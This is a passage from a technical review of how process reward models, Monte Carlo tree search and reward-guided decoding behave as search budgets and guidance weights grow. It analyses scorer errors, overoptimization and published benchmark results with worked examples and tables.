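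The table applies this fuller formula to the acceptance rates that Agrawal and colleagues list for five scorers on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement. The last column is only illustrative because it assumes that half of the answers are correct and that the rates for steps also hold for whole answers.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
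| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 78.8 | 55 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 69.3 | 58 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 49.1 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 41.8 | 66 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 26.1 | 67 |

GenPRM has the highest ceiling of the five, although it rejects almost half of the correct steps and has the lowest overall PRMBench score. A model with a single acceptance rate can't explain losses at larger budgets, because its accuracy only rises towards the ceiling.

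PRISM, Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps for the same unfinished solution, using the same rule that whole-answer reward models use for pairs of answers. About 26,000 pairs came from PRM800K. Agrawal and colleagues increased the total to about 220,000 without new human labels by treating steps from later in a solution as wrong next steps. These examples teach the PRM to score a step lower if it comes too early, even if it is true. That might discourage the very short solutions that Snell and colleagues saw, but it could also penalise valid shortcuts.

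Retraining lowered the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 22% in guided decoding and up to 33% in best-of-*n*, but these maximum gains don't show how the advantage changes with the search budget. The theorem implies that a scorer that accepts fewer wrong answers should keep its advantage as *n* grows. Testing this requires comparing the accuracy of the old and new PRMs over a range of *n*.

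### Training against a generator of mistakes

Retraining on a fixed set of mistakes may leave a PRM open to new ones. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) therefore train two models against each other in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. A generator tries to rewrite a correct step as a wrong one, and the PRM judges the result. The generator earns +1 if the PRM accepts a wrong step, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM earns +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one. Half of the steps the PRM trains on are correct ones from MATH solutions, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM doesn't forget how to catch old mistakes.

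An automatic check decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution, including its numbers and the order of its operations, so it may mislabel a valid step that takes a different route. In Juneja and colleagues' examples, the generator moved from miscounting to subtler errors, such as taking a plain average where the problem calls for a weighted one. The trained PRM still accepted some uses of a theorem whose conditions did not hold.

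The PRM guided four base models, with at most five samples per step. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same search guided by a PRM trained on MCTS data with the ReST-MCTS method.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| JEEBench | +1.2 | +4.7 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.1 | +5.7 | +6.4 | +3.7 |
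| AIME25 | +3.5 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| AMC | +3.3 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +1.4 |

The method did not improve results on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, but it helped on most of the other benchmarks. The differences average 2.3 points, less than the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues report. Some of their averages can't be right, because the listed averages for Gemma-3-27B differ by 12.6 points, while the largest difference on any benchmark is 6.4.

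Five samples per step are too few to show whether the PRM remains reliable in a larger search. A result at one setting also may not carry over to another, since *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best way to use extra computation depends heavily on the base model, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem.

Juneja and colleagues did apply stronger pressure in one experiment, using the PRM's ratings as a reward to train Gemma-3-12B on MATH. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% for the ReST-MCTS PRM and 80.0% for a reward based only on the final answer. Tiwari and colleagues' result was very different, but adversarial training can't fully explain the difference, because the ReST-MCTS PRM also improved the model. Gemma could already solve most of the easier problems similar to those in training, so there were many correct answers to reinforce, whereas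 Tiwari and colleagues' small model had almost none.

### Training on the paths a search visits

A search produces text that independent samples rarely contain, so another remedy is to include that text in the scorer's training data. Snell and colleagues tried a partial version of this. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, and found that even best-of-*n* exploited it easily. Suspecting a mismatch with their own base model, PaLM 2, they retrained on 16 solutions per problem from that model. Beam search with this scorer still lost accuracy on easy problems. The new training data matched the base model's ordinary output, but not necessarily the text that beam search selects from 256 candidates.

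ReST-MCTS trains its PRM on data from tree search. In Juneja and colleagues' tests on MATH500, this PRM put the four base models 3.4 to 5.2 points ahead of Tree of Thoughts, a prompting-based search method. They argue that its labels are unreliable because they depend on final answers, and a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. In one calculus problem, the base model cancelled a factor that equals zero at the point in question and still got the correct value. Juneja and colleagues' own PRM flagged that step, but the ReST-MCTS PRM did not. These tests also used at most five samples per step.

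Shihab and Afrin retrained Qwen's PRM on attacks their search had found on 53 problems, then searched from scratch for new attacks on 54 others. Attacks succeeded on eight of these 54 problems before retraining and on two to four afterwards, depending on the training run. The largest gain from an attack fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half its original size. Retraining on random edits worked at least as well as retraining on the attacks found by search.

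The repaired PRM also became more likely to rate a correct solution above a wrong one, with the probability rising from 0.884 to between 0.915 and 0.935, depending on the training run. Its ratings became slightly less accurate as probabilities, because they rose for correct and corrupted solutions alike. Best-of-4 accuracy was already 100%, so it could not improve. Each new attack had the same budget as the original, 45 attempts per solution. A search of that size now succeeds less often, but the experiment did not test a larger one.

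## Monte Carlo tree search and lookahead at large budgets

A retrained scorer still makes errors, and some versions of MCTS follow the scorer more closely the longer they run. These versions copy AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. Older forms of MCTS judge a position by playing it out to the end, while AlphaZero saves computation by using a value model's prediction instead (*Reasoning Language Models*, 2025). *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method to text.

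### One round of the search

Each node of the search tree is an unfinished answer, and each branch is a possible next step. In each round, called a simulation, the search selects a path from the text written so far to a node it has not yet extended, expands that node, evaluates the text there and passes the rating back up the path. The value model rates unfinished answers in place of a rollout, and a whole-answer scorer rates finished ones.

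After a set number of simulations, the software commits to a next step, drawn at random with a probability that rises with the step's visit count, and starts a new search from there. Feng and colleagues' version can't return to an earlier step after committing, so MCTS can revisit a neglected branch only until the next commitment.

The search expands each node only once, so extra visits can't add a step that the base model didn't propose during that expansion. This matters a lot in Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. When Feng and colleagues raised the maximum number of candidates per node from 6 to 50, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 74.5%.

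### The selection rule

At each node, the search chooses the step with the largest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

As in the MCTS rule given earlier, Q is the step's average rating so far, N and n count visits to the node and to this step, and *c* sets the size of the exploration bonus. The new term, P, is the step's prior, the probability that the base model gives it. At first, the bonus is largest for steps with a high prior. Each visit to a step shrinks its bonus through 1 + n, while visits to other steps from the same node increase it through √N. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule, known as PUCT, as the standard one for reasoning. The earlier rule has no prior, and its bonus grows with √(ln N) instead of √N, a difference that *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) calls heuristic.

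Suppose the correct step in the pencil problem, 3 × 12 = 36, has a prior of 0.6 and a value of 0.55. The wrong step, 12 + 3 = 15, has a prior of 0.1, but the value model overrates it at 0.65. With *c* = 1 and the other candidates ignored, after one visit to each step the correct one scores 0.55 + 0.6 × √2 / 2, or about 0.97, and the wrong one about 0.72. The search then visits the correct step again.

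Each visit to a step lowers that step's total, so the two totals converge. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses this convergence to calculate visit shares without running the search. Setting the totals equal while holding both values fixed gives these approximate counts.

| Total visits | Visits to the correct step, rival valued at 0.65 | Visits to the correct step, rival valued at 0.60 |
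|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 20 |
| 100 | 49 | 71 |
| 400 | 111 | 199 |
| 1,600 | 232 | 448 |

Applying the rule visit by visit also gives 18 of the first 25. With a rival valued at 0.65, the search most often commits to the correct step after 25 visits and to the wrong one after 400. The lead changes hands when N is roughly

( 2c (P₁ − P₂) / (Q₂ − Q₁) )²

where 1 marks the correct step and 2 the wrong one. This gives about 100 visits for a value gap of 0.1 and 400 for a gap of 0.05, so halving the scorer's error postpones the reversal fourfold.

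The value model's error is the same at every budget, but the prior counts for less as the budget grows. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) proves that the visit shares track the policy that best balances a high average value against closeness to the prior. The weight on closeness is c√N / (A + N), where N is the number of visits, A is the number of candidates and c is the exploration constant. In the example, this weight falls from 0.19 at 25 visits to 0.05 at 400, so the base model's preference protects the correct step only at small budgets. If the base model preferred the wrong step and the values were right, a larger budget would help for the same reason, which is why developers use large budgets.

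### When the values change during the search

In a real search, Q changes as the search adds ratings from deeper in the tree. Suppose the value model overrates only the step 12 + 3 = 15 and rates its continuations at 0.40 on average. After two visits, the wrong step's average is (0.65 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.525, already below the correct step's 0.55. Further visits push it towards 0.40, so a larger budget helps in this case.

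If the scorer overrates the whole branch, the average stays near 0.65 and the reversal happens as in the table. It can happen sooner, because selection inside the branch favours the highest-rated continuations, which can raise the average.

Rollouts to finished answers add random noise. If the base model finishes correctly from a step 55% of the time and each rollout scores 1 or 0, the average of 18 rollouts has a standard error of 0.12, which is larger than the gap in the example. With 111 rollouts, the standard error is about 0.05. More visits therefore reduce random error, but not errors shared by every rollout in a branch.

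### Falling accuracy on GSM8K and Game24

Feng and colleagues tested AlphaZero-style search mostly at a few hundred tokens per problem. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) raised the budget to as many as 18,000 tokens. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, and trained a value model on 51 sampled solutions per training problem. They compared the standard search with a repaired version, ReSCALE, using the same value model for both.

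| Problems | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search (%) | ReSCALE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Game24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Game24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Game24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

Each figure averages several combinations of tree width, depth and number of simulations. On GSM8K, the standard search lost 3.1 points between the middle and the largest budget. Its best single combination also fell, from 58.3% to 55.0%, so the decline is probably real. At the largest budget, the standard search only matched best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens.

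The Game24 decline is much weaker evidence because it is only 1.4 points, or about four problems if the test set is the same set of roughly 300 that Feng and colleagues used. The standard search had the highest Game24 accuracy of any combination, 86.7%, at the smallest budget. Accuracy at that budget differed by up to 12 points between combinations, so the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

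Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees that led to wrong answers and found that the standard search had spent most of its visits on a few steps. They report that this imbalance grows with the budget, and that the search then picks the most visited step even if a rarely visited one is better. They don't report how often this happened, or whether the trees that led to correct answers were any more balanced.

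### Gumbel sampling and sequential halving

ReSCALE changes how the search allocates visits at the root, where it has to commit to the next step.

1. The base model writes up to *w* candidate steps. The software takes the logarithm of each step's probability and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.
2. It keeps the *M* candidates with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing *M* different steps at random according to their probabilities, so unlikely steps sometimes get a place.
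3. It divides the simulations equally between rounds, and within each round equally between the surviving candidates.
4. After each round it drops the lower half, ranked by the total from step 1 plus (50 + *m*) × *v*. Here *v* is the candidate's average value so far and *m* is the highest visit count of any candidate.

With eight candidates and 24 simulations, the search runs three rounds of eight simulations. Every candidate gets one simulation, the best four get two more each, and the best two get four more each. Both finalists end with seven visits, so the software compares them on equally large samples. Under the standard rule, one finalist might have had 20 visits and the other only 2 visits.

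Deeper in the tree, ReSCALE also changes how it values unvisited steps, blending the value model's rating of each step with the average value of its visited siblings. The siblings count for more as their visits accumulate. If the value model gives an unvisited step 0.9, and nine visits to its siblings average 0.5, the blended value is (0.9 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.54, so a single very high rating has little influence.

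In an ablation by Ugadiarov and colleagues, the full method reached 60.1% on GSM8K with 50 simulations. Replacing sequential halving with PUCT at the root lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. They ran the ablation at only one setting, so it shows that sequential halving raises accuracy there, but not which component stops the decline at larger budgets. They did not test the blended values separately.

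### The value model's share of the decline

With the same value model, accuracy rose with the search budget under one search rule and fell under the standard rule, so the rule matters. But a perfect value model would not have produced a decline under the standard rule, because the extra visits would have gone to the right steps. The decline requires both an imperfect value model and a rule that amplifies its errors.

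The pencil example suggests that sequential halving cannot correct for a step that the value model consistently overrates. With the wrong step fixed at 0.65 and the correct one at 0.55, the value term favours the wrong step by at least 51 × 0.1 = 5.1, while the priors favour the correct step by only ln 6 ≈ 1.8. ReSCALE would therefore pick the wrong step at least 96% of the time, even at the smallest budget. Its rule relies on the value model more than PUCT does at small budgets, so if the decline on GSM8K had come mainly from consistently overrated steps, ReSCALE should have made the results worse. More likely, the standard search settled on one step too early, while its estimates of the other steps still rested on a few noisy ratings.

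That is an inference, because Ugadiarov and colleagues never varied the value model. They also raised width, depth and the number of simulations together. A wider tree gives the value model more candidates to overrate, and a wider or deeper search can run out of budget before finishing an answer. Feng and colleagues saw this second problem in a variant that restarts every simulation from the beginning of the answer. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 47.8% to 45.9% when they widened the tree from 6 to 10 candidates. They attribute the drop to a token limit that left more problems unanswered.

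Other work attributes more of the problem to the scorer. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) traces neglected branches to scorers whose ratings vary too much, and trains the scorers on smoother targets. Feng and colleagues also found that, at a budget of a few hundred tokens, training the value model on a third as many samples lowered GSM8K accuracy from 52.7% to 49.7%, about as much as Ugadiarov and colleagues' search lost at large budgets.

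A larger budget doesn't always hurt value-guided MCTS. In *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), increasing the number of simulations from 1 to 128 raised accuracy from about 75% to 88% on 500 MATH problems. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from about 30% to 56%, a difference of roughly eight of the 30 problems. Most of the gain came in the first 16 simulations. *Can I Have Your Order?* (2026) used MCTS to choose the order in which a diffusion language model fills in its answer, since such a model doesn't have to write from left to right. Going from 30 to 270 simulations gained less than 2%. Performance didn't decline in either study, but neither compared value models of different quality. Running both of Ugadiarov and colleagues' searches with a weaker and a stronger value model, at every budget, would separate the two causes.

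### Averages, maxima and finished answers

The backup rule also determines how much a scoring error affects the search. Backing up the maximum inflates the value estimates of the branches the search visits most, because of the selection bias described earlier.

Averaging, by contrast, can undervalue a good step. If only one of 20 attempts below a step succeeds, the average is 0.05 but the maximum is 1. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) recommends the maximum when the reward is a test's pass or fail result, because only one success is needed, and an average or sum when the ratings come from a language model. MCTSr, which Wei and colleagues describe, is more cautious than a plain average. It has a language model rate each solution several times and combines the average rating with the lowest.

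*Ensembling Large Language Models with Process Reward-Guided Tree Search* (2024) compared the standard backup with a more optimistic one. The optimistic rule led to finished paths with higher PRM ratings on every dataset, which the paper interprets as a sign of better search. Overoptimization would also raise PRM ratings, so only accuracy can distinguish between the two explanations.

A search can also back up only the ratings of finished answers. This avoids ratings of unfinished text, which are the least reliable, but the search gets no feedback until it completes an answer. Feng and colleagues tried both approaches.

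| Task | Backing up value ratings of unfinished text | Backing up finished answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Game24 (% correct) | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Logic puzzles (% correct) | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Chess endgames (% won) | 96.9 | 94.3 |
| Chat replies, token by token (reward) | 2.22 | 0.16 |

The large difference is on chat replies, where the tree was 64 tokens deep. The comparison isn't exact, since the budgets differed and the search in the last column could choose among several finished answers. The chat figures are also ratings from the reward function the search was optimizing, so they don't measure whether people would prefer the replies.

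Lookahead, which rates a candidate after a few further steps, falls between the two approaches. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) describes the trade-off for diffusion models: a rating taken *k* steps later is more precise but requires *k* more steps of generation. If the search follows one continuation per candidate, the number of ratings it compares stays the same. If it explores every continuation and takes the best, that number grows exponentially with depth, and so do the opportunities for an erroneously high rating to win.

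### Older results on looking deeper

Game researchers noticed in the early 1980s that searching further ahead can produce worse moves, and called this lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews that work. The pathology was strongest in games with many possible moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions and a coarse scoring function. It was rare in real games, though it appeared in some parts of chess.

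Nguyen and Ramanujan found the same effect in MCTS with averaging. They built artificial two-player games in which every position is either won or lost, and a parameter γ sets the chance that a move other than the best one is a blunder. With γ = 1, the search made worse choices as its budget grew, regardless of the other settings. With γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

The decline came from averaging, since they prove that it can occur even when the search uses the true value of every position. Take a game with two moves per turn and γ = 1, where the right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one. One turn later, 100% of the positions that follow the right move are won, compared with 50% of those that follow the wrong move. Over the next two turns, the shares are 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The difference halves each turn, so a search that spreads its visits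 evenly and averages the results becomes less able to identify the right move. The proof needs a very large exploration constant, over 300 for a budget of 100 nodes, but decline appeared in the experiments at much lower settings. Here the decline came from too much exploration, whereas Ugadiarov and colleagues blame too little. The analogy to writing an answer is loose because writing involves no opponent. It applies best to problems where only one continuation of a step works.

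Hallak and colleagues' Atari experiments, described earlier, also involve errors in the values. The worst losses came from looking one move ahead. In Breakout, the ball was falling to the left, and the program's estimates without search correctly favoured moving left. But a one-move search rated the position after moving left lowest, because the program had rarely encountered the positions after the other moves and overrated them. In Frostbite, a one-move search chose the same move as the original program in only 1.96% of situations.

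Their correction subtracts from every unusual branch an amount proportional to

√(ln A) (δₑ√d − δₒ√(d − 1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8

where A is the number of possible moves and *d* is the depth of the search. The two error terms measure how much the estimate for a move changes after one step of lookahead: δₒ for the program's usual move and δₑ for the average of the others. With Frostbite's 18 moves, a depth of 2 and δₑ twice as large as δₒ, the penalty is about 2.8 times δₒ. Hallak and colleagues then multiplied it by a constant that they tuned. In the game BeamRider, the corrected search at depth 4 scored about five times as much as the original program, while in Asteroids the correction made no difference.

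Deeper search also helps in Atari because each extra move adds real points from the game, so the value estimate counts for less. In most language tasks, the only real reward comes with the finished answer, so a deeper search replaces one estimate with another until it reaches the end.

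## Token-by-token guidance and the effect of its weight

Unlike beam search and MCTS, reward-guided decoding commits to each token immediately. A developer chooses the guidance weight and the number *k* of candidate tokens, which are normally the *k* most probable under the base model.

### The rule and a worked choice

For each candidate, the software calculates

token score = ln(probability under the base model) + guidance weight × rating of the text so far, including the token

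It then takes the candidate with the highest score, or draws one at random with a chance proportional to the exponential of its score.

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.60 and a rating of 0.50, and token B has a probability of 0.01 and a rating of 0.70. A's log probability is higher by ln(60), about 4.09, and B's rating is higher by 0.2. B therefore has the higher combined score once the weight on the rating exceeds ln(60)/0.2, or about 20.5. If the token is sampled, the shift toward B is gradual. With A and B as the only candidates, B's chance is 1.6% without guidance, 11% at a weight of 10 and 87% at a weight of 30.

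If B's rating is accurate, guidance has found a good token that the base model would rarely write, but if B should have been rated 0.50, guidance has replaced a likely token with an unlikely one for no gain. A higher weight lets the same rating error promote a less likely token, because overrating a token by *e* multiplies its odds by exp(weight × *e*). An error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at a weight of 10, by 148 at 50 and by about 22,000 at 100. The candidate limit prevents guidance from choosing a token outside the top *k*, however high its rating.

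The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the ratings. Some of the experiments below use weights of 10 to 500 with ratings between 0 and 1, while others use weights of 0.5 to 2.5 with unbounded ratings.

### Where the rating comes from

ARGS (Khanov et al., 2024) scores unfinished text with an ordinary reward model trained only on complete answers. This avoids training a new scorer, but in the pencil problem the model would score "3 × 12 = 36" as if it were the whole reply.

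Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, train the scorer on every prefix of every training text. Each prefix gets the label of the complete text, such as annotators' toxicity rating, and longer prefixes count for more in the training error. The scorer learns roughly the average label of training texts that begin with those words. It is therefore a value model, but its predictions reflect how the training texts continued, and the base model may continue the same prefix differently. The scorer reads from left to right and reuses its earlier computation, so rating 20 candidates per token with a small scorer added only about 3% to the computation needed to run the open model LLaMA 65B.

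Controlled decoding, a 2024 method by Mudgal and colleagues, trains a value model on rollouts. The base model finishes each partial answer, a reward model rates the completed answers, and the value model learns to predict the average rating. The value model is specific to that base model, so switching to another requires new rollouts and training.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, instead train on pairs of prefixes of equal length, one from the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer. They use many prefix lengths and assume that the preferred answer has the better prefix.

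*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that need no separate scorer. They run two versions of a small model, from before and after preference training, and use the ratio of their probabilities for each token to adjust the large model's probabilities. If training raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, a weight of 1 multiplies the large model's probability for that token by 3, and a weight of 3 multiplies it by 27, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

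### What an unfinished answer is worth

Rashid and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained only to compare complete answers may give any rating to unfinished text, because its training places no condition on anything shorter. In their extreme example, every unfinished text gets a rating of 0 and the finished answer gets its full rating. This scorer could rank complete answers perfectly, but it would guide only the choice of the last token.

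The theorem describes what training fails to rule out, but in practice a neural network will probably rate an almost complete answer much like a complete one. Rashid and colleagues showed two people pairs of summaries, some of them cut short, and asked which looked more promising. The reward model's ratings matched their choices on 80% of complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut to a quarter, a half and three-quarters of their length, which is no better than chance. The test had only about ten pairs at each length, though, and people find fragments hard to judge.

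Training on prefixes doesn't fully solve the problem, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) show with a small example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. The best answer shares its opening with two poor ones, and a middling answer opens differently. In the training data, the best answer beats the middling one, which beats both poor ones. The best answer's opening therefore wins only one comparison in three, and the scorer rates it ln(2), about 0.69, below the other opening. At a weight of 1.5, which the 2024 paper used for summaries, guidance would multiply the odds of the middling answer's opening by 2.8.

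They give a similar example for controlled decoding. One opening leads the base model to an answer rated 6 half the time and −6 the other half, so its average is 0. Another opening always leads to an answer rated 4. Controlled decoding prefers the second, although only the first can lead to the best answer.

Rashid and colleagues conclude that the value of an unfinished text should not depend on what the base model would write next. That is true only for very strong guidance. Suppose the aim is to produce each complete answer with a probability proportional to its base-model probability times exp(*w* × *r*), where *w* is the guidance weight and *r* is the final rating. This is the standard target when developers train a model against a scorer. The token rule achieves it exactly if the rating of an unfinished text is

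(1/*w*) ln E[exp(*w* *r*)]

where E averages over all the ways the base model might finish the text. For a very small weight, this is the plain average that controlled decoding uses. For a very large one, it is the rating of the best possible ending. In the example, the exact value favours the risky opening at any weight above about 0.34. Nobody can calculate it for real answers, because the number of possible endings grows exponentially with length.

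FaRMA, the 2025 paper's method, uses the value for very strong guidance. It trains the scorer so that a text's rating equals the highest rating among its one-token extensions, and alternates this with ordinary training on pairs of complete answers. At moderate weights, this target can greatly overvalue an opening. Suppose the base model, continuing from an opening, reaches an answer rated 6 once in a million attempts and an answer rated 0 otherwise. At a weight of 1, the exact value of that opening is 0.0004, but FaRMA's target is 6.

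Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, FaRMA rates every opening of the scorer's highest-rated answer at least as high as any other text. A model that meets this guarantee steers decoding towards the top of the scorer's range, where overoptimization does the most harm. Taking the maximum over a whole vocabulary of noisy ratings should also inflate the values, as Thrun and Schwartz found in Q-learning, but Rashid and colleagues don't measure whether it did.

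### Ratings and judged quality

The next table gives each method's average rating at one setting. In each column, a reward model that scores whole answers, and is separate from the prefix-trained scorers, rated 50 to 100 outputs. The columns use different base models, so they can't be compared. Most standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Method | Summaries, 2024 | Instructions, 2024 | Summaries, 2025 | Dialogue, 2025 |
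|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Training on pairs of prefixes | 2.36 | 0.21 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| FaRMA | – | – | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 | 1.15 | – | – |

ARGS beat unguided sampling by a wide margin on the 2024 summaries, so the ratings of unfinished text were probably somewhat informative there. Part of the gap may come from ARGS always taking the highest-scoring token while the baseline samples at random. FaRMA had the highest rating among these methods in both 2025 columns. It also rates the whole vocabulary in one pass, which reduced the time for 100 summaries from about 30 minutes to 5.

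These are still ratings from a learned scorer. For the 2024 methods, Rashid and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare pairs of outputs. The prefix-trained method beat ARGS in 73% of summary comparisons, but only by 49% to 40% in dialogue and 42% to 35% on instructions, with ties making up the rest. Against best-of-10, it won 55% of summary comparisons but lost by 36% to 53% in dialogue and 29% to 52% on instructions.

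Best-of-10 adds nine times the base model's computation. In the dialogue test, where the base model was Llama-2-7B, guidance added about half the base model's computation. The comparison therefore shows that guidance takes relatively little computation, but not which method is better when both use the same amount.

A small translation test used BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations and so doesn't depend on a reward model. The base model scored 31.7 alone, 29.4 with ARGS and 33.2 with the prefix-trained scorer. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the standard errors are about 3.5, so they could be noise.

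### Raising the weight in the older experiments

The fullest early sweep of the guidance weight comes from Deng and Raffel, who guided GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, away from toxic language. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. "Toxic" below means the percentage of prompts with at least one continuation that the Perspective API, an online rating service, rated toxic. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model. Diversity is the number of distinct word pairs relative to length.

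| Weight | Toxic, *k* = 20 | Perplexity, *k* = 20 | Diversity, *k* = 20 | Toxic, *k* = 50 | Perplexity, *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 11.3 | 0.85 | 25.7 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 12.5 | 0.81 | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 13.1 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 19.0 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 15.9 | 0.79 | 0.1 | 23.6 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.76 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

Up to a weight of about 100, guidance removed almost all the toxicity with little loss of fluency. Raising the weight from 100 to 300 with 20 candidates lowered toxicity by another 0.4 points and raised perplexity by almost half. At these weights, tiny differences in rating determine which token is chosen. A gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the higher-rated token by 148 at a weight of 100 and by more than 3 million at 300. Raising the number of candidates, *k*, from 20 to 50 at the highest weight left toxicity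 unchanged and raised perplexity from 20.0 to 32.8, because guidance could now promote tokens to which the base model gave very low probability.

The pattern was similar in a test of positive and negative sentiment. With 50 candidates, raising the weight from 10 to 60 increased the share of positive continuations of negative prompts from 22% to 64%, and perplexity rose from 18 to 39.

The sweep is clearer evidence of a trade-off than of overoptimization. Toxicity kept falling, according to a judge other than the guiding scorer, while properties that the scorer doesn't rate got worse. Deng and Raffel didn't ask anyone to judge overall quality, and higher perplexity doesn't always mean worse writing.

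The same weight also did less on a different base model. A weight of 100 lowered the toxic share to 0.5% with GPT-2 Large, but only from 21.5% to 8.1% with LLaMA 65B. At a weight of 500, LLaMA reached 1.9%, but its perplexity had risen from 10.4 to 28.6 and its diversity had fallen from 0.80 to 0.70. Deng and Raffel suspect that the scorer split the text into different tokens from LLaMA's, which distorted its ratings. A weight chosen for one base model therefore may not suit another.

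Rashid and colleagues (2024) varied the guidance weight and the number of candidates on a summarization task and found a decline in the ratings from a separate reward model.

| Candidates | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1.0 | Weight 1.5 | Weight 2.0 | Weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 3.31 | 3.65 | 3.72 | 2.20 |
| 10 | −0.02 | 3.35 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 2.65 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.21 | 2.88 |

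With 5 or 10 candidates, the rating dropped by more than a point when the weight rose from 2.0 to 2.5, about four times the combined standard error. The best weight was close to one that lowered the rating sharply. This looks like overoptimization, but the paper doesn't report whether the guiding scorer's own rating kept rising, and the ratings came from another reward model.

With 15 candidates, the rating was still rising at a weight of 2.5, although the paper's text describes a peak at 2.0 for every candidate count. It is also hard to explain why adding five less likely tokens to reach 15 candidates cut the rating from 3.35 to 1.04 at a weight of 1.0, since the base model rarely picks those tokens. The standard errors may understate how much the runs vary. Diversity improved slightly with more candidates and hardly changed with the weight, but the diversity results stop at a weight of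 2.0, before the decline in rating.

### Sweeps from 2025

Guidance can also combine several scorers. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, used two to improve the image descriptions of LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images and text. One scorer, trained on human and automated preferences, penalises objects that aren't in the image. The other estimates how many of the image's objects the caption names. Their method samples 30 candidates for the next sentence and keeps the one with the highest value of

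*w* × (rating for avoiding invented objects) + (1 − *w*) × (rating for naming objects)

Here *w* sets the balance between the scorers, and the base model's probabilities affect the result only through sampling. Mañas and colleagues rate whole sentences because text cut off mid-word can get a misleadingly low rating. Their method is greedy search with sentences as steps. The table shows percentages on images from COCO, a standard captioning dataset.

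| *w* | Named objects that are absent | Captions with an absent object | Image objects that the caption names | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.1 | 48.9 | 81.3 | 90 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 18.2 | 76.0 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 19.3 | 76.8 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 78.6 | 98 |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | 32.6 | 81.6 | 105 |
| 0 | 24.2 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 109 |

With only the object-naming scorer, the captions named more of the objects in the image, but the share of invented objects rose well above the unguided level. This scorer doesn't penalize naming absent objects. In a test, its object detector found 56% of the objects, and 63% of its detections were correct. As written, its formula also counts every named object that resembles a detected one, so a caption might score higher by calling the same person a man, a guy and a pedestrian.

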